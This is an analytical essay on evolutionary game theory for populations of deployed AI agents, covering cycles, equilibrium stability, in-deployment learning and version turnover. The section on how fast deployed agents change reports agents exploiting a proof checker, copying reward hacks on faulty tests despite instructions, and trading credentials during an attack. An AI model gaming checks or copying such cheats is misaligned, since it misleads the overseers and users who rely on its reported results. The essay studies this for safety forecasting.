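That result fails in the outward case, because the shares do not stay above any fixed level. The population becomes almost all trusting agents, then almost all exploiting agents, then almost all checking agents, and each spell lasts about L/W times as long as the one before. With L = 2 and W = 1, the spells double in length, so even the long-run average never settles. A real population would eventually lose a type, and the winner depends on which type it loses first. Exploiting agents take over if checking agents die out first, and checking agents take over if trusting agents die out first.

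In the outward case, the population's average payoff is lowest at the equilibrium, where it is (W − L)/3 = −0.33. A population made up almost entirely of one type earns nearly 0. Cycling therefore makes the population harder to predict but doesn't necessarily make the agents worse off.

*Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) shows that the circular pattern can arise without such artificial payoffs. In its model, groups share the proceeds of a common pool. Cooperators contribute to the pool and defectors don't. Excluders also contribute, but give up some of their payoff to monitor the group and expel defectors. When most of the population cooperates, defectors have the advantage. When defectors are common, excluders outcompete them. Once the defectors are gone, cooperators do better than excluders because they give up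 nothing for monitoring.

In their main example, groups of five play ten rounds on average and the pool triples every contribution. By their formula, the population cycles among the three types if excluders act by the eighth round, but converges to universal defection if they wait until the ninth. A small change in how quickly a service bans bad actors could therefore turn cycling into universal defection, or the reverse.

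Liu and colleagues also let agents switch strategy at random. The oscillation persisted when switching was rare, but above a critical rate the population converged to a stable mixture. The three-type marketplace behaves similarly. If each agent switches to a randomly chosen type at a rate m, the growth rate of any deviation from equal shares falls by m. With W = 1 and L = 2, that growth rate is 1/6 without switching, so the equilibrium becomes stable once m exceeds 1/6. Some random experimentation by users can therefore make an equilibrium forecast more reliable.

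### Small steps that still push outward

The orbits in the middle case exist only when the population updates continuously. If it updates in discrete steps, it spirals outward, however small the steps, because each step follows a straight line tangent to the orbit and so ends slightly outside it.

Under exponential weights, the three payoffs add up to zero when W = L, so multiplying the shares by e^(η × payoff) leaves their product xyz unchanged. The population's average payoff is also zero and the exponential function curves upward, so the shares add up to more than one before rescaling unless all payoffs are equal. Rescaling therefore shrinks the product at every update. The reproduction rule converges at every step size in the two-strategy games discussed earlier, but here it also shrinks the product. It multiplies the shares by three factors whose mean is one, and the product of three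 unequal positive numbers with mean one is always below one.

The drift is slow when steps are small. With W = L = 1 and a step size of 0.1, a small deviation grows by about 20% per loop of about 109 updates. A forecaster who watched for a few loops might mistake the drift for a stable orbit.

Discrete updates can also destabilise the inward case. Near the equilibrium, exponential weights converges only if

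η < 12(W − L) / [(W − L)² + 3(W + L)²].

For W = 2 and L = 1, the limit is 0.43. The relaxation time in that game is 6 units, so one update can cover at most a fourteenth of a relaxation time, compared with two relaxation times in the game of aggressive and restrained agents. If wins are only 10% larger than losses, the limit falls to 0.09. An ESS in a game with a circular structure therefore deserves much less confidence than one in a game like Hawk-Dove, unless the forecaster has good reason to think that updating is gradual.

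### Cycles that chance keeps going

A finite population can cycle persistently even around an equilibrium that is stable in theory. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, worked out when this happens in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In any single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Their agents always cooperate, always defect or play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Tit-for-tat players receive a slightly reduced payoff because they have to remember that move. New agents sometimes adopt a random strategy instead of their parent's.

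In an infinite population with enough of this random variation, the mixture of all three strategies is stable, and the population spirals into it. Bladon and colleagues then simulated 10,000 agents under four update rules, choosing settings at which every rule has a stable mixture. The strategies' shares kept oscillating under all four rules.

Random births and deaths constantly disturb a finite population's equilibrium. The population spirals back toward equilibrium after each disturbance, but new disturbances arrive before it settles. The result is an irregular oscillation with a typical period, about 125 time units in one example from Bladon and colleagues. The size of the swings falls with the square root of the number of agents, so a population a hundred times larger has swings a tenth as large. The swings also grow as the equilibrium gets closer to instability. Bladon and colleagues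 calculate that, for some settings, the swings remain comparable in size to the strategy shares themselves in populations of up to about 10,000.

Suppose the marketplace in the example has 1,000 agents, and random copying replaces each of them about once per unit of time. With W = 2 and L = 1, chance makes each type's share fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. With W = 1.1 and L = 1, the standard deviation is about 12 points, because the pull towards equilibrium is ten times weaker. When W = 2, a disturbance mostly fades before the population completes a single loop, so an observer would see little more than noise. When W = 1.1, it lasts for about six loops and looks like a genuine cycle.

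Short observation periods are especially risky in these games. Bladon and colleagues point out that an observer who watches for much less than one cycle may find cooperation consistently dominant. If a full cycle took a year, a safety team that monitored deployed agents for a month could mistake a good or bad phase for a lasting state.

### What no updating rule can guarantee

Agents that adapted by a better rule than the replicator dynamics could still fail to reach equilibrium in some games. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved that, under a sufficiently strict meaning of "reach", no continuous rule reaches equilibrium in every game if the players' current mixed strategies alone determine the next ones. The theorem applies in both continuous and discrete time, and it covers even rules that are unrealistic or increase no one's payoff.

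The strict meaning uses chain recurrent states, which are states the players can return to by following the rule with occasional nudges, however small the nudges have to be. Resting points and all points on a cycle are chain recurrent. Milionis and colleagues require the chain recurrent states to be exactly the Nash equilibria, so that the rule leads to equilibria and no other state can recur. They give a game with two players and three strategies each for which no rule meets this requirement. Under any rule, some starting points lead the players to cycle, to settle on something that is not an equilibrium, or to leave an equilibrium they had reached.

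The proof compares the shape of this game's set of equilibria, which is a closed ring, with the shape of the space of all strategy pairs, which is solid and has no hole. If a rule satisfied the requirement, the ring would attract the entire space. That is possible only if the two have matching topological features, and they don't, because only the ring has a hole.

Even in the games covered by the theorem, a rule can lead to equilibrium from every start, as Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. One can always choose an equilibrium and send the players straight towards it from wherever they are. Every start then ends at an equilibrium, even in the ring game. But tiny nudges could carry the players along the ring, from one equilibrium to the next, until the rule took them back through non-equilibrium states to where they began.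 A weaker definition of convergence allows this loop, which the strict requirement forbids.

The game in the proof is also degenerate, meaning it depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs. Almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the ring into a few separate equilibria. Milionis and colleagues prove that for every nondegenerate game, some rule meets the strict requirement. The theorem therefore leaves open how typical games behave under the rules that agents actually use.

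Accepting approximate equilibria does not remove the obstacle. In the ring game, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the approximate equilibria still form a thickened ring at a tolerance of 0.09. The hole closes somewhere between 0.09 and 0.12. In the game of aggressive and restrained agents, a tolerance of 0.09 on the same scale would accept any population within 11 percentage points of the 25% equilibrium. A thick ring survives small changes in the payoffs, so this version of the theorem no longer depends on exact coincidences. It holds for a set of games with positive measure, which means that randomly drawn payoffs have some chance of landing in it.

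This is less limiting than it sounds, because the recurrent states must now be all the approximate equilibria and nothing else. Almost every game in this set is nondegenerate, so it has a rule that converges to exact equilibria. These meet any tolerance, so the rule is enough for an analyst who only wants the population to end up somewhere within the tolerance.

The theorem also does not cover rules that use memory or chance. Milionis and colleagues mention a random rule by Hart and Mas-Colell that reaches approximate equilibria almost certainly. Language-model agents usually have both memory and randomness, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. But it undermines the general argument that players who keep adapting must eventually reach an equilibrium.

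Biggar and colleagues think the real obstacle is computation. A rule that sends players straight towards an equilibrium depends on where the equilibrium is, and nobody has a fast method for finding equilibria in large games. They show that using such a rule would be as hard as finding an equilibrium, because anyone who could quickly compute the direction of movement at a single point could then search for an equilibrium along a line in that direction, which they prove is easy. A second family of convergent rules is intractable for a related reason. They also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no convergent rule can have both quickly computable steps and a quickly computable measure of its progress.

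They conjecture that no rule with quickly computable steps converges to equilibrium in every game, unless equilibria are easy to find. This is still open, and they give reasons to expect that the usual style of proof will not settle it. Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns the hardest games as the number of strategies grows. With three types of agent, one can compute the equilibrium by hand. If such a population cycles, it does so because agents respond to their current payoffs, not because the equilibrium is hard to compute.

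### Which games to worry about

Populations cannot cycle under slow updating in potential games, because a single quantity rises whenever an agent gains by switching strategies. Agents therefore cannot keep improving their payoffs and return to where they started. Many congestion problems are potential games, including simple models of a shared service that slows down as more agents use it. Every game with two strategies and a single population is also a potential game. In the game of aggressive and restrained agents, the quantity is 0.5x − x², where x is the share of aggressive agents. Its derivative, 0.5 − 2x, is aggression's payoff advantage over restraint, so the quantity peaks when 25% of agents are aggressive.

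One can check whether a three-strategy game has a potential by comparing two sums of payoffs. The first sum adds the payoffs of the first type against the second, the second against the third, and the third against the first. The second sum adds the payoffs of the second type against the first, the third against the second, and the first against the third. In a potential game the two sums are equal. In the marketplace they are −3L and 3W, about as far apart as the payoffs allow, so the marketplace is not a potential game.

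Biggar and colleagues list three classes of games with known convergence results: potential games, two-player zero-sum games, and two-player games in which one side has only two strategies. These results hold only for particular update rules. For example, the marketplace with W = L is a zero-sum game, but the replicator dynamics orbits its equilibrium without ever getting closer. An analyst therefore needs to know both that the game belongs to a convergent class and that the agents' update rule converges in that class.

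A simple count gives a rough idea of how common cycles are outside these classes. In a one-population game with randomly drawn payoffs, each strategy has a best reply, which may be itself. With three strategies, there are 27 equally likely patterns of best replies, and two of them, or about 7%, form a circle through all three. With ten strategies, the chance that best replies form at least one circle of three or more is about 45%.

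These percentages are not estimates of how often populations cycle. The inward case above also has a circle, and a game with a circle may have a strict equilibrium that attracts most starting points. Real payoffs also aren't random. Still, the count suggests that circular patterns are rare in small textbook games but common once agents have many strategies to choose from. Milionis and colleagues also cite numerical work by Sanders, Farmer and Galla suggesting that chaos is typical in games with many players. The possible behaviours of AI agents are hard even to list, so analysts need evidence before they assume that a population of these agents won't cycle.

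### Cycles among people and evolving programs

These cycles also occur in experiments with people. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2014) had groups of eight people play games with this circular structure in continuous time. Each player's payoff came from playing against the whole group, and a colour-coded map showed which choices were currently profitable. When the software let players change their strategies only slowly, the mix of strategies went through distinct cycles. The size, frequency and direction of the cycles agreed with standard models of learning.

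In a group of eight, chance alone could keep a cycle going around a stable equilibrium, so seeing a cycle does not prove that the equilibrium is unstable. An earlier experiment by the same authors, *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009), examined stability more directly. It used two versions of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy called "Dumb". Each version had a single mixed equilibrium, which was stable under learning in one and unstable in the other. TASP stands for "time average of the Shapley polygon", the average position along the loop that certain learning processes follow as they move away from equilibrium. In a fully symmetric game, such as the marketplace, this average is a third of each type, the same as the Nash equilibrium, so telling the two apart requires a less symmetric game.

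In the 2014 experiment, Cason and colleagues found that the Nash equilibrium approximated average play fairly well, and that the TASP accounted for some regularities that the equilibrium did not. Someone who needed only the average could therefore have relied on the equilibrium, even though the group kept moving around it.

The evidence is less clear for people who all choose at the same time in separate rounds. Cason and colleagues found weak cycles or none in their control treatments of this kind. This is surprising because, mathematically, separate rounds should push a population outward. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects what it describes as two mathematical mistakes in the method for counting cycles, and reports significant cycles in all of these treatments. The corrected result fits the theory better, but it relies on the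 same data, so a new experiment would be more convincing than either count.

Language models have produced similar patterns when writing programs that fight each other. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified the programs. In each round, an evolutionary search looked for a new program that did well against earlier champions, and the best one it found became the next champion. Kumar and colleagues ran the search from 96 starting programs and varied how many earlier champions each new program had to face.

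A cycle here means three champions that beat each other in a circle. When newcomers faced the last ten champions instead of only the latest one, the total number of cycles fell by 77%. A likely reason is that a program that beats the latest champion with a narrow trick may lose to an older one, so such tricks no longer suffice against ten opponents.

The 77% compares two ways of running the process, so it does not show that cycles fade over time within a run. Kumar and colleagues do report some evidence on that question. Within a run, the champions' performance against a fixed set of human-written programs changed less and less from round to round. They attribute part of this slowdown to the design, since each additional opponent makes less difference when there are already many. The slowdown was also weak. It was visible only across many runs together, and their fitted curve implies that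 full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

Unlike a market of AI agents, the experiment had no market shares, and old champions never changed. A newcomer faced the most recent champions even if they would have become unpopular in a real market. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how developers test than about how versions spread. A developer who tunes each release to beat the current market leader is close to the setting with the most cycles. Also testing against a long archive of past agents should make cycles less likely, if the archive includes strategies that have disappeared from the market but could come back.

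## Agents that learn during deployment while versions compete

Unlike a champion in the Core War experiment, which never changed once it had won, deployed agents change because they read other agents' work, keep notes and copy what succeeds. Users are therefore choosing between the changed versions, which may differ from what the developers released. How much this matters for a forecast depends largely on how fast agents learn during deployment compared with the speed of version selection.

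### Learning that finishes before versions spread

Biologists face the same problem with animals that learn. *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2014) separates a behavioural timescale, on which an animal adjusts its actions during its life, from a generational timescale, on which selection acts on its learning rule. If learning is much faster than selection, an animal's success depends mostly on its payoffs after it has learned. The competing strategies are then learning rules, and the ESS test applies to those rules instead of to the actions they produce.

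Dridi and Lehmann describe a learning rule by a few numbers, such as how well the agent remembers past payoffs and how strongly it prefers the action with the best record. One special case is a rule from Harley's 1981 paper on evolutionarily stable learning. The agent keeps a running total of what each action has earned, discounts older payoffs, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total. In the running example, with a constant added to keep payoffs from being negative, the average mix stops changing only if aggression and restraint earn the same, which happens at 25% aggression, or if agents have dropped one of them. A population of these learners can therefore reach the equilibrium without any version gaining or losing share.

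Suppose a developer now releases a version that is always aggressive. If agents can't tell which version they are facing, the learners become less aggressive until 25% of all actions are aggressive again. Both actions then earn 0.375, so the new version earns the same as the learners and its share can drift anywhere between zero and 25%. The equilibrium still predicts the population's behaviour, but not which versions people use.

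The outcome is worse if agents can recognise the new version. Learners discover that fighting it costs them 1.5 on average and that yielding costs nothing, so they yield to it. Among themselves they keep playing the 25% mixture, which earns each of them 0.375. Version selection therefore acts on these payoffs:

| Payoff after learning to | against the always-aggressive version | against a learner |
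|---|---|---|
| the always-aggressive version | −1.5 | 1 |
| a learner | 0 | 0.375 |

If the always-aggressive version makes up a share z of the population, it earns 1 − 2.5z and a learner earns 0.375(1 − z). These are equal at z = 0.625/2.125, or about 29%. At that point every agent earns about 0.26, and 42% of all moves are aggressive. The always-aggressive version profits because the other agents learn. This equilibrium is stable, but it belongs to a different game from the one the analyst wrote down.

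Experimentation also changes the level of aggression. Suppose every agent tracks the average payoff of each action and is e^(4g) times as likely to choose the better action as the worse one, where g is the gap between their average payoffs. The population then settles at about 34% aggression, because agents keep trying the less profitable action. An agent that always took the better action would earn 0.33 in this population, while the experimenters average 0.27. Version selection would therefore favour agents that experiment less, and aggression would fall back towards 25%.

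That correction depends on the game staying the same. Dridi and Lehmann note that selection favours learning only when the environment varies, and in their model the game changes at random. A version that had stopped experimenting would be slow to notice such a change. They also find that the amount of exploration can interact unintuitively with other features of a learning rule that evolve alongside it, so the winning rule is hard to predict.

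Learning need not bring a population to an ESS, even over many generations. In *On learning and the evolutionarily stable strategy*, Hines and Bishop (1983) showed that if offspring learn their strategy imperfectly, the population can become more diverse and its average strategy can differ appreciably from an ESS. A developer who trains a new model on transcripts of an old one also passes on behaviour imperfectly.

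Replacing the original payoffs with payoffs after learning has a precedent in population genetics. *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (Lessard, 2024) reviews models in which individuals move between groups much faster than strategies spread. In the limit of large groups, the population behaves like a single well-mixed one playing an "effective game" whose payoffs are weighted averages over the groups. This requires the fast process to converge while the shares of the strategies stay fixed, which learning may not do. If agents in the marketplace of the previous section learned to trust, exploit and check in an endless cycle, selection would depend on average payoffs over the cycle, and in the outward case those averages might never settle.

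### Learning at a similar speed or slower

If learning is much slower than version selection, each version's strategy is its behaviour at release, and the original payoffs apply. The market run by Pilgrim and colleagues was close to this limit because its agents had no memory. If agents have memory, an analyst can ignore learning only when it is very slow.

To see why, consider a version that benefits from its own popularity, perhaps because developers build tools for it. Other agents learn to be guarded when they meet it often, and forget this when they don't. Let v be the amount by which the version's share exceeds its equilibrium value, and b the amount by which guardedness exceeds its own. Near the equilibrium, suppose

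dv/dt = 0.2v − b,

db/dt = r(v − 0.5b).

On its own, the version's deviation grows at a rate of 0.2. Guardedness counteracts the deviation with strength 1, responds to it with strength 1, and decays at a rate of 0.5. The number r is the speed of learning relative to version selection.

At equilibrium both rates are zero, so b = 0.2v and v = 0.5b. Substituting gives v = 0.1v, so v and b are both zero. The equilibrium is the same for every positive r, so finding it doesn't require knowing how fast agents learn.

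Stability does depend on r. In a system of two linear equations, deviations die out if two conditions hold. The sum of the effects that the variables have on themselves must be negative, and the determinant must be positive. The determinant is

0.2 × (−0.5r) − (−1) × r = 0.9r,

which is positive for any positive r. The sum is 0.2 − 0.5r, which is negative only if r is above 0.4. At r = 0.4 the population oscillates with an angular frequency of √0.36 = 0.6, so each cycle takes 2π/0.6, or about 10.5 time units.

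| Relative speed of learning, r | Length of a cycle | Deviation after one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14.9 | 2.1 times its original size |
| 0.4 | 10.5 | unchanged |
| 1 | 6.7 | 37% of its original size |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3% of its original size |

Slow learning causes these swings because guardedness is still rising after the version's share has peaked. It therefore pushes the share well below equilibrium, and then fades too slowly. The equations hold only near the equilibrium, so we can't use them to determine whether growing swings end in a permanent cycle or in the loss of the version.

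Assuming instantaneous learning and ignoring learning both work poorly in the middle of this range. If learning were instantaneous, b would always equal 2v, the version's deviation would follow dv/dt = −1.8v, and the relaxation time would be 0.56 units. At r = 1 this correctly predicts stability, but the actual relaxation time is 6.7 units, twelve times as long. At r = 0.05, if a version starts above its equilibrium share, its excess peaks after about five time units at 1.6 times its initial size. The excess is gone by eleven units, when a forecast that ignores learning would put it at about nine times its initial size.

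Faster learning stabilises the equilibrium in this example only because the version reinforces itself and guardedness does not. In the running example, the aggressive share corrects itself at a rate of 0.375, so replacing 0.2 with −0.375 makes the equilibrium stable at every speed of learning.

The danger reverses if the learned behaviour feeds on itself, as it would if agents copied a tactic more readily when more of their peers used it. Take

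dv/dt = −0.375v − b,

db/dt = r(v + 0.25b).

The sum is now −0.375 + 0.25r, so the equilibrium is stable, and the forecast holds, only if learning is slow enough to keep r below 1.5. An analyst therefore needs to know which process is self-reinforcing as well as how fast each one is.

### Strategies that change a shared resource

The second variable could be the state of a shared service or data source instead of something the agents learn, since their current behaviour changes that resource, which then changes their later payoffs. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, modelled this for a commons that one strategy degrades and the other restores. They found that the system can oscillate between a depleted commons and a replenished one.

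Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, gave the resource dynamics of its own, so that it regrows or decays when left alone. Let x be the share of agents using a low-impact strategy and n the quality of the environment, from 0 to 1. The share x follows the replicator dynamics. For a pollutant that decays at a rate of 1, the environment follows

dn/dt = ε(x − n),

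where ε is the speed of environmental change relative to strategic change. They describe the payoffs by four incentives, two for leading a change of strategy and two for following one. In one of their examples, when the environment is poor, the low-impact strategy has an advantage of 1 if nobody else uses it and 3 if everybody does. When the environment is rich, the high-impact strategy has an advantage of 2 if nobody else uses it and 1 if everybody does.

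With these numbers, the advantage of the low-impact strategy is 1 + 2x − n(2 + 3x). At equilibrium n equals x, which gives x² = 1/3, so about 58% of agents use the low-impact strategy whatever the value of ε. Near that point, a deviation in x grows at a rate of about 0.065 with n held fixed, while a deviation in n decays at rate ε with x held fixed. The same calculation as before shows that the equilibrium is stable if ε is above 0.065. In this game, a service would keep cycling if its quality changed more than about fifteen times as slowly as its users' strategies.

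Tilman and colleagues show that cycles require more than slow feedback. When there are incentives to lead change in both directions, the product of the incentives to follow must also exceed the product of the incentives to lead. In the example, these products are 3 and 2 respectively. In the simplest model of harvesting a common resource, the profit from heavy use depends only on the state of the resource and not directly on how many others are heavy users, so the model does not meet this condition and never cycles at any feedback speed.

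Tilman and colleagues then extended the harvesting model in two ways. Cycles appeared when skills improved as more people used the same method, but not when market prices fell as the harvest grew. AI agents that share scripts and notes seem closer to the model with improving skills, since a tactic becomes easier to use once others have written it down.

Relative speed can also decide which strategies survive. In another of their examples, the population can settle at a mixture with about 41% low-impact agents if the environment responds quickly. At intermediate speeds, the population either cycles or goes to 100% low-impact agents, depending on where it starts. If the environment responds slowly enough, every mixed population goes to 100% low-impact agents.

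In the model by Weitz and colleagues, by contrast, relative speed doesn't affect whether the oscillations persist. Tilman and colleagues attribute this to the environment having no dynamics of its own. The equivalent change in the version example would be to stop guardedness from decaying. The sum would then be 0.2 for every r, so no speed of learning could stabilise the equilibrium. Tilman and colleagues treat the model by Weitz and colleagues as a limiting case in which every part of the environment tips at the same threshold, and they find that relative speed has an effect again once the thresholds vary.

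These models mostly track the shares of fixed strategies. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) raises the newer question of how the feedback changes when individuals also adapt to their past interactions. Deployed agents would combine all of these processes, since they learn, their versions compete, and they degrade the services they share.

### How fast deployed agents change

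Recent experiments suggest that agents can pick up a new tactic within minutes. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, reports on a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems and shared accepted proofs through a library. Their instructions forbade cheating, but one agent found a weakness in the automatic checker and used it to get invalid proofs accepted. Other agents learned the tactic from the library or direct messages, and it spread through the group in roughly 27 minutes. The agents had solved 37 problems properly before the discovery, and the tactic accounted for the remaining 34.

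Only about 14% of the agents used the tactic, including 5% that had followed the rules at first. About 24% raised alarms, and 62% never became aware of it. A forecast of the share of rule-breaking agents would have been a poor guide to the damage, since a small minority produced nearly half of the accepted proofs. Competition probably made this worse. The first accepted submission closed a problem for everyone else, so honest agents lost problems they were still working on.

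If version selection takes a month to change shares noticeably, 27 minutes is about 1,600 times faster. Learning therefore seems to finish first here, and the warnings appeared within the same run. But Kumari reports that the agents that raised alarms could not remove false proofs, reopen problems or block anyone, and that nobody monitored their bug reports in real time. The effect of a response matters as well as its speed. In the version example, the equilibrium is unstable at every speed if the product of the two couplings is below 0.1.

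In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) isolated the effect of seeing another agent cheat. The agents had fixed weights, so any change came from what they read. Each worked on a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and was told not to cheat. A single accepted cheat in the team's record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and from 17% to 58% for its gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

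These versions respond differently to bad examples, and that response is part of an agent's learning rule, so their learning rules differ. Which version spreads depends on what users can see. A user who checks only whether the tests pass would favour the versions that copy cheats, while one who reads the code might favour Claude Opus 5.5.

Vaid also tracked how cheating spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' code from the previous round. One agent in each network always cheated. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, growing by about 40% per round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is the self-reinforcing kind of learning, where learning faster makes an equilibrium less stable. Pushback did have an effect here, as cheating was at 12% rather than 30% after three rounds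 when honest agents posted warnings.

The agents did not retain what they learned, though. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, barely above the 32% baseline. A population can therefore learn very quickly and still return to the behaviour it had at release whenever conversations end. The stability condition depends on how fast a tactic fades as well as how fast it spreads, so an analyst needs to measure both.

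Shared records can preserve more than private notes do. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) treats an agent's memory files as its genetic code. The agent changes this code by adding to it, and successful agents pass on all or part of theirs. The paper calls its model a stylised picture of a speculative far future, but finds a partial parallel in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents in that incident exchanged discoveries and credentials on an improvised message board. Messages there carried information and goals from one evaluation exercise to the next, and later agents accepted them.

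This seems to conflict with Vaid's result on notes, but Vaid's second agent faced a new problem, for which the old cheat was of little direct use, while the board held material that later agents could use against the same target. If useful tactics outlast the agents that found them, they can spread through several versions at once, and the versions' shares become a poor guide to behaviour. Persistent material may also change much more slowly than an agent's context. A company that reviews its agents' shared library once a month changes it about as fast as users change versions. At similar speeds, the relative speed of the two changes can decide whether an equilibrium is stable.

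Copies of the same model may also learn the same things at the same time. In a Cooperative AI Foundation post, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson warns that misalignment arising in context could be correlated across instances. If one text changes thousands of agents in the same way, the population makes one large update, whereas the equations above assume many small ones. Fast learning could then satisfy the condition r > 0.4 and still overshoot, because the limit on step size also applies.

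## New versions that arrive before the population has settled

Learning changes agents that are already in use, while releasing a new version can add a strategy that the original analysis did not include. If new versions arrive faster than the population adjusts to them, the population may never get close to the equilibrium for any one set of strategies.

### How quickly versions turn over

Turnover is easiest to measure in capability. The research group Epoch AI combines each model's benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the leader changed 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and the median lead lasted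 about seven weeks. Releases also come in clusters. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists launches by SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot AI between 8 and 16 July 2026.

A model can gain or lose this lead without gaining or losing users. Some leads are smaller than the measurement error. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, but the uncertainty range for each is more than eleven points wide. Users also care about price, speed and what their existing tools support, none of which a capability score measures.

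There is some evidence on use, but it covers a single product. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the vast majority of ChatGPT usage had moved to GPT-5.2, released seven weeks earlier, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The shift was very fast, but OpenAI decides which models ChatGPT offers and which one users get by default, and a new default moves most of them at once. This is closer to the large steps discussed earlier than to users copying successful agents one by one, and it doesn't show how users move between companies.

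Versions also disappear for reasons unrelated to how well they do. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new releases, with at least 60 days' notice (*Model deprecations*). OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models in its API. Individual products can drop versions much sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT about four months after its release but kept it in the API. GitHub (2026) scheduled the removal of Claude Opus 4.6 from its coding assistant Copilot for 1 September 2026, less than seven months after release, although Anthropic still lists the model as active. In the replicator dynamics, a strategy's share shrinks only if it earns less than average, but a company can retire a version that is doing well.

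Release counts, however, may overstate how often the game changes. A new version matters for the forecast only if it behaves differently in the game or changes the payoffs. Anthropic lists 16 active models at once, but in the running example, two versions that handle conflicts in the same way count as one strategy.

### How long a takeover takes

If a new version has a growth advantage of s per week, the log odds of its share rise by s each week. Growing from a 1% share to a 99% share raises the log odds from −4.6 to 4.6, which takes 9.2/s weeks.

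With s = 0.2, the odds grow by 22% a week and the takeover lasts 46 weeks. After seven weeks the version has only about 4% of the population. To finish in seven weeks, it would need an s of about 1.3, which multiplies its odds by 3.7 every week. The same formula gives the advantage that a version needs to get from 1% to 99% before it is withdrawn:

| Version and channel | Weeks from release to withdrawal | Advantage needed per week |
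|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT | 17 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in GitHub Copilot | 30 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 in Anthropic's API | 52 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's API | 61 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 in OpenAI's API | 70 | 0.13 |

A version with an advantage of 0.2 would have time to take over in any of the three API cases if nothing better came out in the meantime. Suppose instead that a better version comes out every seven weeks, starts with 1% of the population, and has an advantage of 0.2 over its immediate predecessor. The population then settles into a repeating pattern. At each release, the three preceding versions have 13%, 43%, and 35% of the population, from newest to oldest. Each version peaks at about 47%, about 16 weeks after its release, when two newer versions are already growing.

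Each version in this sequence would take over if it faced only its predecessors, but none ever has a majority. A forecaster who compared the versions in pairs would therefore mispredict the makeup of the population, even with every comparison correct.

### One newcomer at a time

Many predictions for finite populations assume that new strategies arrive one at a time. Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, explain the reasoning, which comes from a result by Fudenberg and Imhof. When new strategies are very rare, a population using a single strategy waits a long time for a new one, which then dies out or takes over before the next appears.

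The population is therefore almost always in a state where everyone uses the same strategy, and the analyst needs only each newcomer's chance of fixation. With two strategies A and B that arise equally often, the population spends a fraction φ_A/(φ_A + φ_B) of its time with everyone using A, where φ_A is the chance that a single A agent takes over a population of B agents and φ_B is the chance of the reverse. This greatly reduces computation. For two interacting populations, each with 20 agents and four strategies, the analyst has to track 16 states instead of about three million.

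Substantive conclusions can depend on the assumption that newcomers are rare. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (Lim, 2020) studies investors who hand over money and trustees who decide how much of the proceeds to return. Deterministic evolutionary models predict no trust, but Lim finds that full trust and nearly full trustworthiness can be the most common outcome if investors respond strongly to payoffs and trustees respond weakly. This would be encouraging for agents that delegate work to each other, but Lim derives the result for the limit in which newcomers almost never appear.

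*The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (Gokhale, Iwasa and colleagues, 2009) gives a simple argument for how rare newcomers must be in the neutral case, where the newcomer is exactly as good as the residents. In a population of N agents, a neutral newcomer that takes over needs N − 1 generations on average. If each new agent has a probability μ of using a new strategy, newcomers appear every 1/(μN) generations. The time between newcomers is much longer than the time a takeover needs only if μ is far below 1/N². In a population of 1,000 agents, that means far less than one newcomer per thousand generations.

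This threshold is stricter than necessary. Most newcomers die out almost immediately, and a neutral newcomer takes on average about ln N generations to vanish or take over, which is roughly seven for 1,000 agents. In *How small are small mutation rates?*, Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2012) compared the true long-run distribution with the simplified one and found that a rate below about 1/(N ln N) is low enough, except in games where each strategy does best against the other.

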